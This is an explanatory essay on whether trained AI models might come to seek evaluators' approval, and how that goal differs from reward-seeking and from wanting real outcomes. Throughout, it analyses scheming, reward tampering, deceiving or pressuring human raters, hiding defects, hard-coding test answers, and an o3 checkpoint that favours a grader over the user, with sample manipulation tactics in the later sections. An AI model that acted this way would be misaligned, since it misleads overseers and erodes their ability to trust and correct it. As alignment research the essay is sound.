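# Evaluator approval as an AI model's goal, between reward and real outcomes

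## Reward, approval and real outcomes in the training of a model

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person (a *rater*), another model or an automatic test. After enough of this training, a model may come to act as though it had a goal, but the scores alone do not determine which goal. An *outcome-directed agent* has the goal of bringing about some state of the world, such as software that works. A *reward-seeker* has the goal of getting a high reward, the number that the algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken the preceding behaviour. An *approval-seeker* has a goal between these two, which is to have the grader judge its work favourably, for its own sake.

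Saying that a model "wants" something doesn't imply that it has feelings. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models will fake good motives to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) treats a model as goal-directed if it makes sense to describe it as making and carrying out plans toward an objective. Most researchers treat approval-seeking as a form of reward-seeking rather than as a separate goal. This is usually harmless, because the grader's approval and the reward rise and fall together in ordinary training. They diverge when some step between them fails, either on its own or because the model interfered with it.

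### From an action to a deployed model

In the textbook version of reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward that depends on the state. It tries to maximize the expected sum of these rewards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid world where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around, and the reward at time t is

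R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

The textbook assumes that this formula is correct and that the agent receives the number it gives. Everitt and colleagues drop both assumptions. They distinguish the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the *observed* reward, which the agent actually receives.

For a modern neural network the loop is simple to state. As Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), describes it, developers feed the model an example of the task, give it a numerical score, and use an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent to tweak the model in the direction that would have scored higher. They repeat this millions or billions of times. The scoring step hides a good deal of machinery, though. Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program that miscalculates invoices,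 and a rater reviews the repair. The full chain runs like this:

1. **Action.** The model edits the code and writes a summary of what it changed.
2. **Result.** The program now calculates invoices correctly, or it doesn't.
3. **What the grader sees.** The rater reads the summary and the output of a few tests.
4. **Judgment.** The rater concludes that the repair is good or bad. Approval is a favourable conclusion at this step.
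5. **Recorded rating.** The rater enters 6 out of 7, and a database stores the entry.
6. **Reward.** Software converts the entry into the number that the training algorithm uses.
7. **Weight update.** The algorithm changes the model's weights (its internal numerical settings), which makes similar behaviour more or less likely.
8. **Influence in deployment.** The company releases the updated model, or declines to, and the tendencies that survived training shape what the model does for users.

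Approval comes after the result and before the reward. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises the agent's observed reward. The order matters because influencing a thing can be a means to reward only if the thing lies on a path from the agent's decision to the reward in a causal diagram.

The same test separates the three goals if approval replaces reward, although Everitt and colleagues do not make this substitution. An approval-seeker may have reason to influence the result, the summary, the test output and the rater. It has no reason to alter the database entry, since that does not change what the rater thought, unless the rater will look at the entry again and be swayed by it. A reward-seeker may well have reason to alter the entry. An agent that wants working invoices gains nothing from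 any of this, except where a good rating helps it produce more working invoices later. A path from an action to an agent's goal shows only that the agent may have a motive for the action, while the lack of a path shows that it has none.

The steps in the chain are also harder to separate when the grader is a machine. Many developers train a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's judgments and then scores the first model's work in place of those people. Its judgment is a number, so steps 4 and 5 nearly merge, and "approval" means little more than a high output. When the grader is an automatic test, approval means a pass. The gap between approval and reward is widest when a person does the grading.

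### How the links fail

The simplest failure occurs when the grader rewards something slightly different from what the designer wanted, so the model can fail without tricking it. In a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Under its definition, a proxy is "unhackable" only if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

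Human raters are imperfect proxies too. Cotra imagines a financial adviser model that gets approval when its customers make money and learns to put their money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. The rater reads the account statement correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Training can also go wrong earlier, in what the grader sees. Cotra suggests that a model might edit the cameras or sensors people use to monitor events. In a real case from 2026, graders instead saw more than their designers intended. OpenAI has a policy against letting graders score a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write misleading reasoning. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company disclosed that graders had scored chains of thought despite this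 policy in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the graders were language models that read transcripts and produced scores. OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models' reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

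The reward can differ from the evaluator's judgment because a rater mistypes or a bug scrambles an entry. An agent could also tamper with the software to raise its reward without anyone's approval. Everitt and colleagues point to a flaw in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could in principle use it to set its score directly. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update to make its reward function always return the maximum.

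A forum post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, sorts such cases by where they occur. In specification gaming, the agent arranges the world so that the reward function gives a high value its creators did not intend. In input tampering, the agent gives the reward function the inputs it would receive if things were going well. The agent can also change the reward function itself or, in what the post calls wireheading proper, interfere with the signal on its way into the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" for tampering with either the reward function's code or its output. These categories fit less neatly when the grader is a person. Hiding a failed test from a rater looks like input tampering. Talking the rater into lower standards looks more like changing the reward function, although here that function is the rater's own judgment.

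The last two links, from reward to weight update and from trained model to actual use, receive less attention. A weight update strengthens whatever produced the reward, whether or not the model was aiming at reward, so a high score does not reveal the model's motive. A model that trains well may still not get used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and restored limited access.

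While every link between the real outcome and the reward holds, the training data fit each goal equally well. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that if people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfied them, an agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The same ambiguity applies to approval. If the program worked, the rater liked it, the entry was right and the software ran, the episode is consistent with both "make the program work" and "make the rater like it".

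### What counts as an episode

How far into the future such a goal would extend depends on what counts as an "episode". Carlsmith defines an episode, roughly, as the unit of time such that training will not actively penalize a model for ignoring everything that happens after it. He calls this the *incentivized* episode. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but no longer, because no weight update responds to anything after 1 July.

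The *intuitive* episode is whatever natural unit developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. People tend to assume that it matches the period over which training shapes the model's behaviour, and Carlsmith uses an experiment by David Krueger and colleagues (2020) to show that it may not. Each day an agent can either take +1 reward for itself or cooperate by giving +10 to the next day's agent. When each day is treated as an episode, agents trained with policy gradients, a standard method, learn to take the +1, as expected if each day stood alone. With certain settings, agents trained with Q-learning cooperate close to 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignores reward from later days. Carlsmith's explanation is that Q-learning tracks the average reward that has accompanied each action. An agent that usually cooperates has usually received +10 from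 the day before, and the algorithm credits that reward to cooperating. Training therefore shaped behaviour across days, even though each day was defined as a separate episode.

*Fitness-Seekers* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, January 2026) defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward with the current action, which is easier to apply to language models. An episode need not match a transcript. For example, if developers train a model to do a task and then confess any cheating, but reward the confession separately, the confession is its own episode.

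Training directly pressures a model to optimize only for results within the episode, but the model can learn a goal that extends beyond it. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes but learns the goal of collecting them over all time. It might score just as well as a model whose goal covers only the ten minutes.

### Carlsmith's classes

Carlsmith sorts the models that training might produce by what they aim at. He mainly distinguishes models by whether they engage in *training-gaming*, which means that they understand the process that trains them and deliberately try to do well according to some part of it.

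| Class | What the model wants | What it does with gold coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training saint | The thing that developers reward | Collects coins because it wants coins |
| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Something that went along with it in training | Collects anything gold, and takes gold cupcakes when they are easier to get |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | To do well by some component of the reward process, for its own sake | Collects coins because coins score |
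| Schemer | Power later, for itself or other AIs | Collects coins because scoring well now leads to power |

He estimated about a 25% chance that using ordinary methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level and understands its own situation would produce a schemer. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* later split his last class in two. It kept "training-time schemer" for a model that games training to gain power, and used "behavioral schemer" for one that eventually takes substantial action to gain long-term power over its developers.

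Carlsmith's class of reward-on-the-episode seekers covers models whose goal is "some component of the reward process". He describes that process as starting with information about the model's behaviour, which he calls sensor data. An evaluator, which may be a human, a reward model or some other automatic process, then assigns a reward. A computer stores the reward, and the algorithm uses it to update the weights. His examples of how reward-seekers might differ include manipulating sensor readings, manipulating human or reward-model evaluations, and altering numbers in databases. Since human evaluations are among these components, the class includes approval-seekers whose goal stops at the end of the episode. Carlsmith expects that models fixed on different components might generalize very differently, but he groups them together because the components are tightly correlated during training.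 That is reasonable in a report about schemers, but it doesn't help readers who are asking about approval.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who commented on a draft, thought approval should be more central. He considered a model whose goal is human approval the most plausible kind of sycophant or reward-maximizer that training might produce. Carlsmith replied that when people grade the work, the *specified* goal is most naturally the thing they approve of, such as helpfulness or honesty, just as gold coins are the specified goal of the coin task. On this view, a model whose goal is the approval itself is gaming the training.

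How we classify a model that seeks its evaluators' approval depends on where the task ends and the grading begins, and Carlsmith admits that this line is blurry. If a company trains a model to write jokes that its raters like, pleasing the raters is arguably the task itself, so the approval-seeker would count as a "training saint", a model that pursues the specified goal. Nobody would say this about a model trained to handle invoices, because handling them correctly is a separate goal from pleasing the raters.

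### Sycophants and fitness-seekers

Two years before that report, Cotra had described three types of model, one of which has approval itself as its goal. Her analogy is an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no references and only the tests a child can devise. Some candidates are *saints*, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. *Schemers* want the company for their own purposes. *Sycophants* want to make the child happy in the short term, or to satisfy the letter of the instructions, regardless of the later consequences. In AI, sycophants are models that "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval".

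Her schemers also seek approval, but only as a means to other goals. She imagines a drug-design model that comes to care about understanding physics and chemistry. It acts helpful in training so that the algorithm won't change its curiosity. Unlike a sycophant, it stops seeking approval once humans can no longer control it.

The sycophant is only a rough example of an approval-seeker. Pleasing the child and following the child's instructions to the letter are different aims, and they conflict whenever the instructions are bad. In one of Cotra's examples, a journalism model "gets high approval" when many people read its articles, so it fabricates exciting stories. That model pursues readership. Cotra was arguing that graders can go wrong and that a model might exploit this, and she didn't need to say exactly which part of the grading the model cared about to make that point.

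Mallen is more exact about position in the chain. A *fitness-seeker* is a model that wants influence through deployment, or wants something causally close before it. (A motive is "fit", in this usage, if training and selection tend to keep it.) Reward-on-the-episode seekers are the familiar case. A *deployment influence seeker* wants to be the model that developers put to work, even at the cost of reward. Between them comes the *return-on-the-action seeker*. Return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later rewards counting for less:

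G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Policy-gradient methods reinforce an action in proportion to its return, so return affects the weight update more directly than reward does. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, every action has the same return, and a model whose goal is return behaves just like one whose goal is reward on the episode.

Approval comes before reward in the causal chain. In a footnote, Mallen extends reward-seeking to models that want something "extremely close causally upstream" of the reward variable, such as the score a reward model would assign. That score becomes the reward almost automatically. A human rater's good opinion affects the reward only after the rater enters a rating and software processes it, so whether it counts as close is a matter of degree. The footnote does not mention human raters. Mallen excludes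 motives much further upstream, such as a habit of hard-coding the answers to faulty tests.

In an appendix to the essay, Mallen describes a related case, which he credits to Sam Marks, in which an AI wants above all for things to look good to the developer and for the developer never to notice anything that would prompt a fix. Mallen considers this motivation highly natural and thinks it could produce misalignment that is hard to notice even if the AI isn't scheming. It overlaps with approval-seeking but isn't quite the same, because this AI would be content enough if the developer never looked at its work, while an approval-seeker would get no approval.

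## What a model that aims at approval could be aiming at

A model that aims at approval succeeds only if someone looks at its work and thinks well of it. This leaves open whose good opinion the model aims at, and whether it aims at that opinion itself or only at the score based on it. Ordinary training data can't settle these questions, just as it can't show whether a model aims at approval or at real outcomes.

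### The rating, the judgment and the judge

Suppose a rater named Ruth reviews every invoice repair in a training run. She reads the model's summary of a repair, decides that the repair is good and enters 7 out of 7. A model trained on her ratings might aim to have a 7 recorded in the database, or it might aim for Ruth to decide that the repair is good, whatever score she then enters. If it aims at her judgment, it might be aiming at the judgment of Ruth in particular or of whoever is grading.

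Wanting the 7 is close to wanting reward, because software computes the reward from Ruth's entry, but a stored number and the reward can differ. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) distinguishes the reward number in the log files from the reward that the training algorithm uses. An AI that changed only the log would get the number it wanted, but training would not reinforce what it did. Mallen's later essay for Redwood Research describes the reverse case, in which a bug lets a model overwrite the reward that the algorithm uses. A model that wants this reward exploits the bug even though the tests fail and the log still shows a low score. Ruth's entry comes before both numbers, so changing it early enough normally changes both.

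Once Ruth stops grading, it matters whether the model wants her approval or the approval of whoever does the grading. If the company promotes her, a model that wants Ruth's approval still has reason to care what she thinks of its work, even though her opinion no longer affects training. A model that wants the grader's approval will care about her successor's opinion instead. Ordinary training seems more likely to produce the second goal, because developers usually employ many raters and rarely tell the model who graded what, so no one person's opinion predicts the reward well. A model that worked for months under one named supervisor might come to want that person's approval.

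The grader's job can also extend beyond training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a grader can be a reward model in training, an automatic grader in an evaluation, or a monitor that watches a deployed model. A model that learned to please graders in this broad sense could keep finding new ones long after Ruth's last rating.

### Approval as an end and as a means

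Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They call a reward-seeker *terminal* if it values reward, or the good opinion of a grader or overseer, for its own sake, and *instrumental* if it tries to satisfy graders to protect something else, such as its chance of gaining influence later. Their definition covers both because both kinds of model follow their beliefs about the grader as long as someone oversees them. The two behave differently once graders can no longer affect anything the instrumental model cares about, since it then has no reason to satisfy them.

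The approval-seeker in this discussion wants approval as an end in itself. This definition is narrower than their category, which combines approval and reward. A model can also pursue approval as a means without being a schemer. An agent that wants working invoices may want Ruth to like its repair because the company installs only the repairs she likes. An ordinary reward-seeker also wants her approval as a means, since that is normally how it gets reward.

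So a model that plainly tries to please its grader might have any of these goals. One way to tell them apart is to offer the model a way to achieve its further goal without involving the grader. A reward-seeker would accept write access to the ratings database and stop seeking Ruth's approval. An agent that cares about invoices would accept permission to install its repair without review. Neither offer would help an approval-seeker achieve its goal.

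### Approval-seeking and sycophancy

Researchers usually use "sycophancy" to mean the behaviour of agreeing with people, praising their work or telling them what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Cotra uses it to mean the motive of seeking approval. The behaviour and the motive are only weak evidence of each other, though the shared word makes it easy to infer the motive from the behaviour.

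A model may flatter people out of habit, because flattery scored well in training, without representing anyone's opinion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes a parallel point about reward hacking. A model can learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without ever reasoning about the reward process, and a model that does reason about what graders reward can behave well without reward hacking. Likewise, an approval-seeker whose rater marks down flattery has good reason to be blunt.

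It also matters whom the model is trying to please. In one of the researchers' transcripts, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 receives a request for a random odd number, along with an apparently stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewards even outputs. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. This is an attempt to satisfy the grader at the user's expense, not sycophancy toward the user, although the transcript doesn't show whether the model was aiming for a favourable judgment or just a score. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

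To check their method, Højmark and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, each to be broadly sycophantic to a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. When the researchers taught the copies that these parties wanted different things, each copy sided with its own party on short Python tasks. The test can identify whose preferences a model follows, but it cannot show whether the model wants that party's approval, because it would write the same code either way.

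Work that looks better than it is raises a similar problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes "apparent success seeking" in current models and attributes the misalignment mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. Several motives could lead a model to respond to those incentives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* expects a fitness-seeker to guess how someone might check its work and to do well only on those checks. But it also notes that an AI might do poor work on hard-to-check tasks, even if it was trying to do well, because training gave it too little feedback to learn what good work looks like. Approval-seeking would be a third explanation for work that is polished but faulty.

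### Four cases

The versions of the goal can lead to different verdicts in unusual cases. None of the works discussed so far applies approval goals to the four cases in this table, and the verdicts follow from the definitions alone.

| Case | Model wants a high recorded rating | Model wants Ruth's approval | Model wants the approval of whoever grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth dislikes the work, but someone forges a high rating | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
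| A lenient rater replaces Ruth and approves | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| Ruth dies before judging | Satisfied only if a high rating gets into the database anyway | Not satisfied | Satisfied only if a successor approves |
| Ruth approves because the model deceived her | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

A goal of "the rater's actual judgment" settles the first and last cases, but to settle the middle two we also need to know whether "the rater" means Ruth or whoever holds her job.

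The forged record is the clearest case, because the entry leaves Ruth's opinion as it was, whoever forged it.

If a lenient grader replaced Ruth, who is stricter, a model that wants approval from whoever grades it would get more approval for less work. Such a model has a reason to prefer lenient graders and possibly to help choose them, which bears on whether it would manipulate the grading. A model attached to Ruth herself, rather than to her standards, would gain nothing from the replacement, but it would gain if she became lenient.

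Ruth's death is a harder case. Højmark and colleagues observe that when no grader is present, the approval that a reward-seeker was tracking is "undefined", so nothing ties its behaviour to what the developers intend. If the company appoints a successor, a model that wants the approval of whoever is grading can pursue it again, but a model that wants Ruth's approval never can, unless its goal is defined by the judgment she *would* have made. It could then carry on exactly as before, because what she would have judged doesn't depend on her being alive. This is a different kind of goal, closer to wanting the approval of an idealized overseer.

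An approval-seeking model might also keep trying to please a rater when no one is going to grade it. In his essay for Redwood Research, Mallen describes fitness-seekers that behave similarly because they "condition" on being in training, meaning that they choose whichever action would be best if they were in training, however strong the evidence that they aren't. One reason to expect this, he writes, is that a model that doesn't condition might slack off whenever it wrongly concludes that training is over, and would lose reward for it. He adds that the pressure to condition may be weak if the model is never as confident during training that it is deployed as it later is in deployment.

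Deceiving the rater counts as success under all three goals, and this verdict is the most open to dispute. Ruth approves of a repair that she believes makes the program work, but no such repair exists. Someone could say that the model's real work has therefore won no approval, just as a novelist gets no praise for her book when the critic has read a different one. But Ruth has still judged this submission favourably, though for bad reasons. A model could coherently want either a favourable judgment or a well-founded favourable judgment. The table uses the first goal because approval here means the grader's favourable judgment, whether or not it is correct.

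### When the grader is a program

The same cases apply to automatic graders, though some of them lose their meaning. For a unit test, a short program that checks whether code gives the expected output, forging the record means editing the results file after the test fails. A lenient replacement is an easier test, and the equivalent of Ruth's death is a test that crashes before it runs. The closest thing to deception is code that recognizes the test's inputs and prints the expected answers. The test then passes, but no one has come to believe anything false, because a test has no beliefs.

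A model can therefore get a test's approval for work that no person would endorse. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) evaluates models on coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests. It also uses a set of tasks that includes a thank-you note scored by counting phrases such as "grateful". A model that fills the note with such phrases gets a high score, which is the only approval this grader can give, but the people who wrote the scoring rule would probably dislike the note.

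A reward model is closer to a rater, since its output is supposed to estimate what people would think of a piece of work, so it can be wrong in a way that a phrase counter can't. A model that seeks approval could therefore aim at either the reward model's score or the opinion of the people the reward model imitates. A misleading answer that scores well achieves only the first aim if those people would notice that it is misleading.

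Many training runs combine several graders. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, a coding agent's reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a reward model's score. They point out that aiming to pass the correct tests isn't enough to maximize this reward, because the agent could earn more by also passing the faulty tests and raising the reward model's score. With several graders, "the grader's approval" has no single meaning. A model could aim for one grader's approval, be indifferent to the others', and still earn a fairly high reward.

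### An assistant with a false belief

Some models would behave like reward-seekers or approval-seekers without having either goal. In the appendix to his essay for Redwood Research, Mallen describes an AI that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant and tries to follow instructions as the user intends them. Training has distorted its beliefs so that it thinks the user wants whatever training will reward, and it therefore behaves mostly like a reward-seeker. Mallen suggests that it might be more inclined to behave well if someone convinced it that the user didn't want this behavior.

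Mallen and Shlegeris explain how such a belief could arise. Suppose an aligned model gets a poor reward because it refused to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. The weight update might make the model want to hard-code answers. It might instead leave the model's goal unchanged and make it believe that the developers wanted hard-coded answers.

The same thing could happen with approval. An assistant might believe that the user wants whatever Ruth will like. We can distinguish it from an approval-seeker by having a user who will never grade the work say that she doesn't want hard-coded answers. The assistant should then stop hard-coding them, while the approval-seeker will continue if it expects Ruth to like the result. If Ruth makes the request herself, both will stop, so the test can't distinguish them.

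Højmark and colleagues had to deal with this possibility, which they call *belief transfer*. Teaching a model that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) might lead it to write more of them, but perhaps only because it inferred that users like them too. So they fine-tuned the model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style and the user or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. A model that believed these documents would have to write different code to satisfy the grader than to serve the user.

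A result from Khursheed and colleagues is a reason for caution about how much good it would do to correct the belief. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against helping with serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests reworded as maths problems. By the end, the reasoning before 92% of its harmful answers included an argument that its rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Without the constitution training, the figure was 34%. On its face, the model still means to follow its rules but has misunderstood them.

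But reminding the models of the constitution, either in their instructions or at the start of their reasoning, did not bring the rate of harmful answers back near its earlier level. The researchers call the arguments motivated reasoning, which fits, because a model that had only mistaken the rules should correct itself when shown their text. The comparison with Mallen's assistant is loose, since a reminder of a rule is weaker than a user saying plainly that she doesn't want this answer. Still, the result shows that a model's stated belief about what people want may not be what drives its behaviour.

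### A worked example: the sales report

The numbers in this example are invented. A company asks an agent to repair a quarterly sales report that counts some orders twice. The agent doesn't have time to fix the whole fault. A rater will look at the report and record a rating, and software will turn the rating into reward. The agent has three options.

The model can partly repair the report and state what is still wrong. The rater then approves with probability 0.7, and the report has a real value of 0.8, where a fully correct report would be worth 1. The model can instead conceal the defect by adjusting the totals until they look consistent. The rater then approves with probability 0.9, but the report is worth only 0.3, and a later audit exposes the concealment with probability 0.6. Or the model can leave the report alone and overwrite the recorded rating. It then receives reward with probability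 0.95, but the rater actually approves of the report with probability 0.1, and the report's real value is 0.

For the first two options, assume that the database records the rater's judgment unchanged, so the chance of reward equals the chance of approval. Assume also that the audit comes after the agent receives its reward, and that the real value of 0.3 already includes the audit's effects.

| Option | Chance of reward | Chance of actual approval | Real value | Who chooses it |
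| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest partial repair | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Outcome-directed agent |
| Concealing the defect | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Seeker of present approval |
| Overwriting the rating | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 | Reward-seeker |

Each agent chooses the option with the highest figure in the column it cares about. An approval-seeker chooses differently from a reward-seeker when records can be forged, and differently from an outcome-directed agent when raters can be deceived. A model that wants a high recorded rating makes the same choice as the reward-seeker. The approval-seeker ignores the audit because it cares about the rater's opinion at the time of grading. If it also cared about her opinion after the audit, it would have to take the audit into account.

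The three choices depend on how secure the records are and how well the rater checks. If the company protected its database so that overwriting succeeded less than 90% of the time, the reward-seeker would also conceal the defect, and its choice would not distinguish it from the approval-seeker. If the rater also checked the totals carefully enough to push the approval rate for concealment below 70%, the approval-seeker would make the honest repair. The reward-seeker would do the same if overwriting succeeded less than 70% of the time, and all three agents would then make the honest repair for different reasons.

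Real models may also have mixed motives, as Mallen expects of fitness-seekers in his essay for Redwood Research. Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to the chance of actual approval and 1 − *w* to real value. Its score for each option is:

- honest partial repair: 0.7*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.1*w*
- concealing the defect: 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.6*w*
- overwriting the rating: 0.1*w*

Overwriting is never the best option. Concealing beats the honest repair only when *w* is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71, so an agent that cared twice as much about approval as about real value (*w* = 0.67) would still repair the report honestly. The exact threshold depends on the common scale that the example assumes for approval and real value.

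## Whether an approval-seeker would manipulate its rater

In the sales-report example the approval-seeker hid a defect, but the invented numbers made that the winning choice. The general argument that an approval-seeker would manipulate its rater runs like this:

1. The model wants the rater to judge its work favourably.
2. It can affect her judgment by means other than good work.
3. Some of those means are cheaper than good work, or more likely to succeed.
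4. Nothing else that the model wants rules them out.
5. So the model uses them.

A model that plans competently will manipulate its rater on any task where all four premises hold. None of the premises holds for every model or every task, so it matters how often all four hold at once.

### Why feedback invites control of its source

On the test that Everitt and colleagues proposed, a causal path from an action to an agent's goal can give the agent a motive. When a person does the grading, two paths to approval bypass the result:

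```
action --> result --> what the rater sees --> judgment --> rating --> reward
  |                           ^                  ^
  +---------------------------+                  |
  |                                              |
  +-------------> the rater's state -------------+
```

Developers have in mind a model that earns approval by doing good work, which the rater sees is good. But the model can also choose what the rater sees, whatever the result was, or change her beliefs, standards, mood or remaining attention.

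Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define the value of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) as the utility u that the agent expects if it follows the policy:

V(π) = E[u | do(π)]

The expression do(π) means that the agent's actions come from π, and the expectation covers everything those actions cause. If we replace u with the rater's judgment, counting approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, V becomes the probability of approval, however the agent obtains it. Wearing the rater down therefore raises V as much as fixing the program does, if both increase the probability of approval by the same amount.

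Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) state in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a system to maximize a signal gives it an incentive to influence the signal's source by any means possible. Securing the ratings database doesn't reduce this incentive in an approval-seeker, because the approval it seeks has to come from the rater. Some designs remove the incentive by having the agent predict a rating instead of trying to bring one about.

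### Earned approval

One objection to the first premise is that the model may not want approval won by trickery. A chess player who wants to win, and not just to collect the prize money, gains nothing by moving a piece while her opponent is out of the room, because the result won't be a win. Similarly, a model could want *earned* approval, meaning that the rater approves because the work is good by the standards she would apply if she knew the relevant facts. If the model deceives Ruth, who rates invoice repairs, about one of them, it can't have her earned approval for that repair.

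This objection is sound, but it replaces the approval-seeker's goal with a more demanding one, earned approval, which is closer to wanting good work. A model with that goal would still choose a repair whose merits Ruth can see over a better one whose merits she can't.

A model with this goal could also go wrong because it has to judge for itself whether its work would earn approval. If it overrates the work, it may regard a little concealment as helping Ruth reach the right answer. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their trained models a hidden scratchpad. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but more often it was distorted to justify whatever the training had rewarded. And if "her standards" means the ones Ruth holds when she grades, the model could earn her approval by first persuading her to expect less.

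When a model is rewarded for approval, a deceived rater's approval brings the same reward as a well-informed rater's. A model that won't deceive a rater to win approval therefore loses reward whenever it could have fooled her. That reluctance would have to come from another part of its training.

### Means other than good work

The second premise is the easiest to support. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which human evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Agreeing with people is one way to win approval without doing better work.

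Manipulation means influencing a rater in ways that bypass or corrupt her assessment of the work. A model can mislead her with true statements, by listing the nine tests that passed and omitting the tenth, which failed. It can also make false statements, such as reporting a test that it never ran. If she seldom reads long files to the end, it can exploit that weakness by putting the doubtful code there. Or it can pressure her by saying that customers will go unpaid unless she signs off tonight.

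Selective presentation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary summarizing, since every summary leaves something out. A reasonable test is whether Ruth would stand by her judgment if she learned what the model had omitted and why.

Pressuring the rater is less useful to an approval-seeker than to a reward-seeker. A frightened rater may enter 7 out of 7 while still thinking the repair is bad, which gives the model reward but not her approval. An approval-seeker gains from pressure only if it changes what she thinks, for example by leaving her no time to find the fault.

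Current models are very good at changing what people think, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. In the last, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7.

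The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). People were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of false claims hardly correlated with their sense that their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

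A rater with a long, confident report and ten minutes to judge it is in a similar position, although she can run the program, whereas nobody can run a policy proposal to see if it works. The researchers also told the models to persuade, so these results measure ability, not inclination. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again a median of ten months later, but a model that seeks approval only at the time of grading wouldn't need the effect to last.

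### When manipulation beats honest work

The third premise depends on how hard the task is and how well the rater checks. Suppose that honest work wins approval with probability *h*, and that manipulation wins it with probability *m* if the rater doesn't notice. She notices with probability *d* and then disapproves. Manipulation has the better chance when

(1 − *d*)*m* > *h*, or equivalently *d* < 1 − *h*/*m*.

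Let *m* be 0.9. If the model can do the task well and *h* is 0.85, honest work is the better choice once the rater notices more than about 6% of manipulation. If the model can barely do the task and *h* is 0.2, that threshold rises to about 78%. An approval-seeker therefore has most reason to manipulate when it can't do the work and the rater can't easily check. Checking is the weak point with citations. As *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains, only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and training on people's preferences skips this laborious step.

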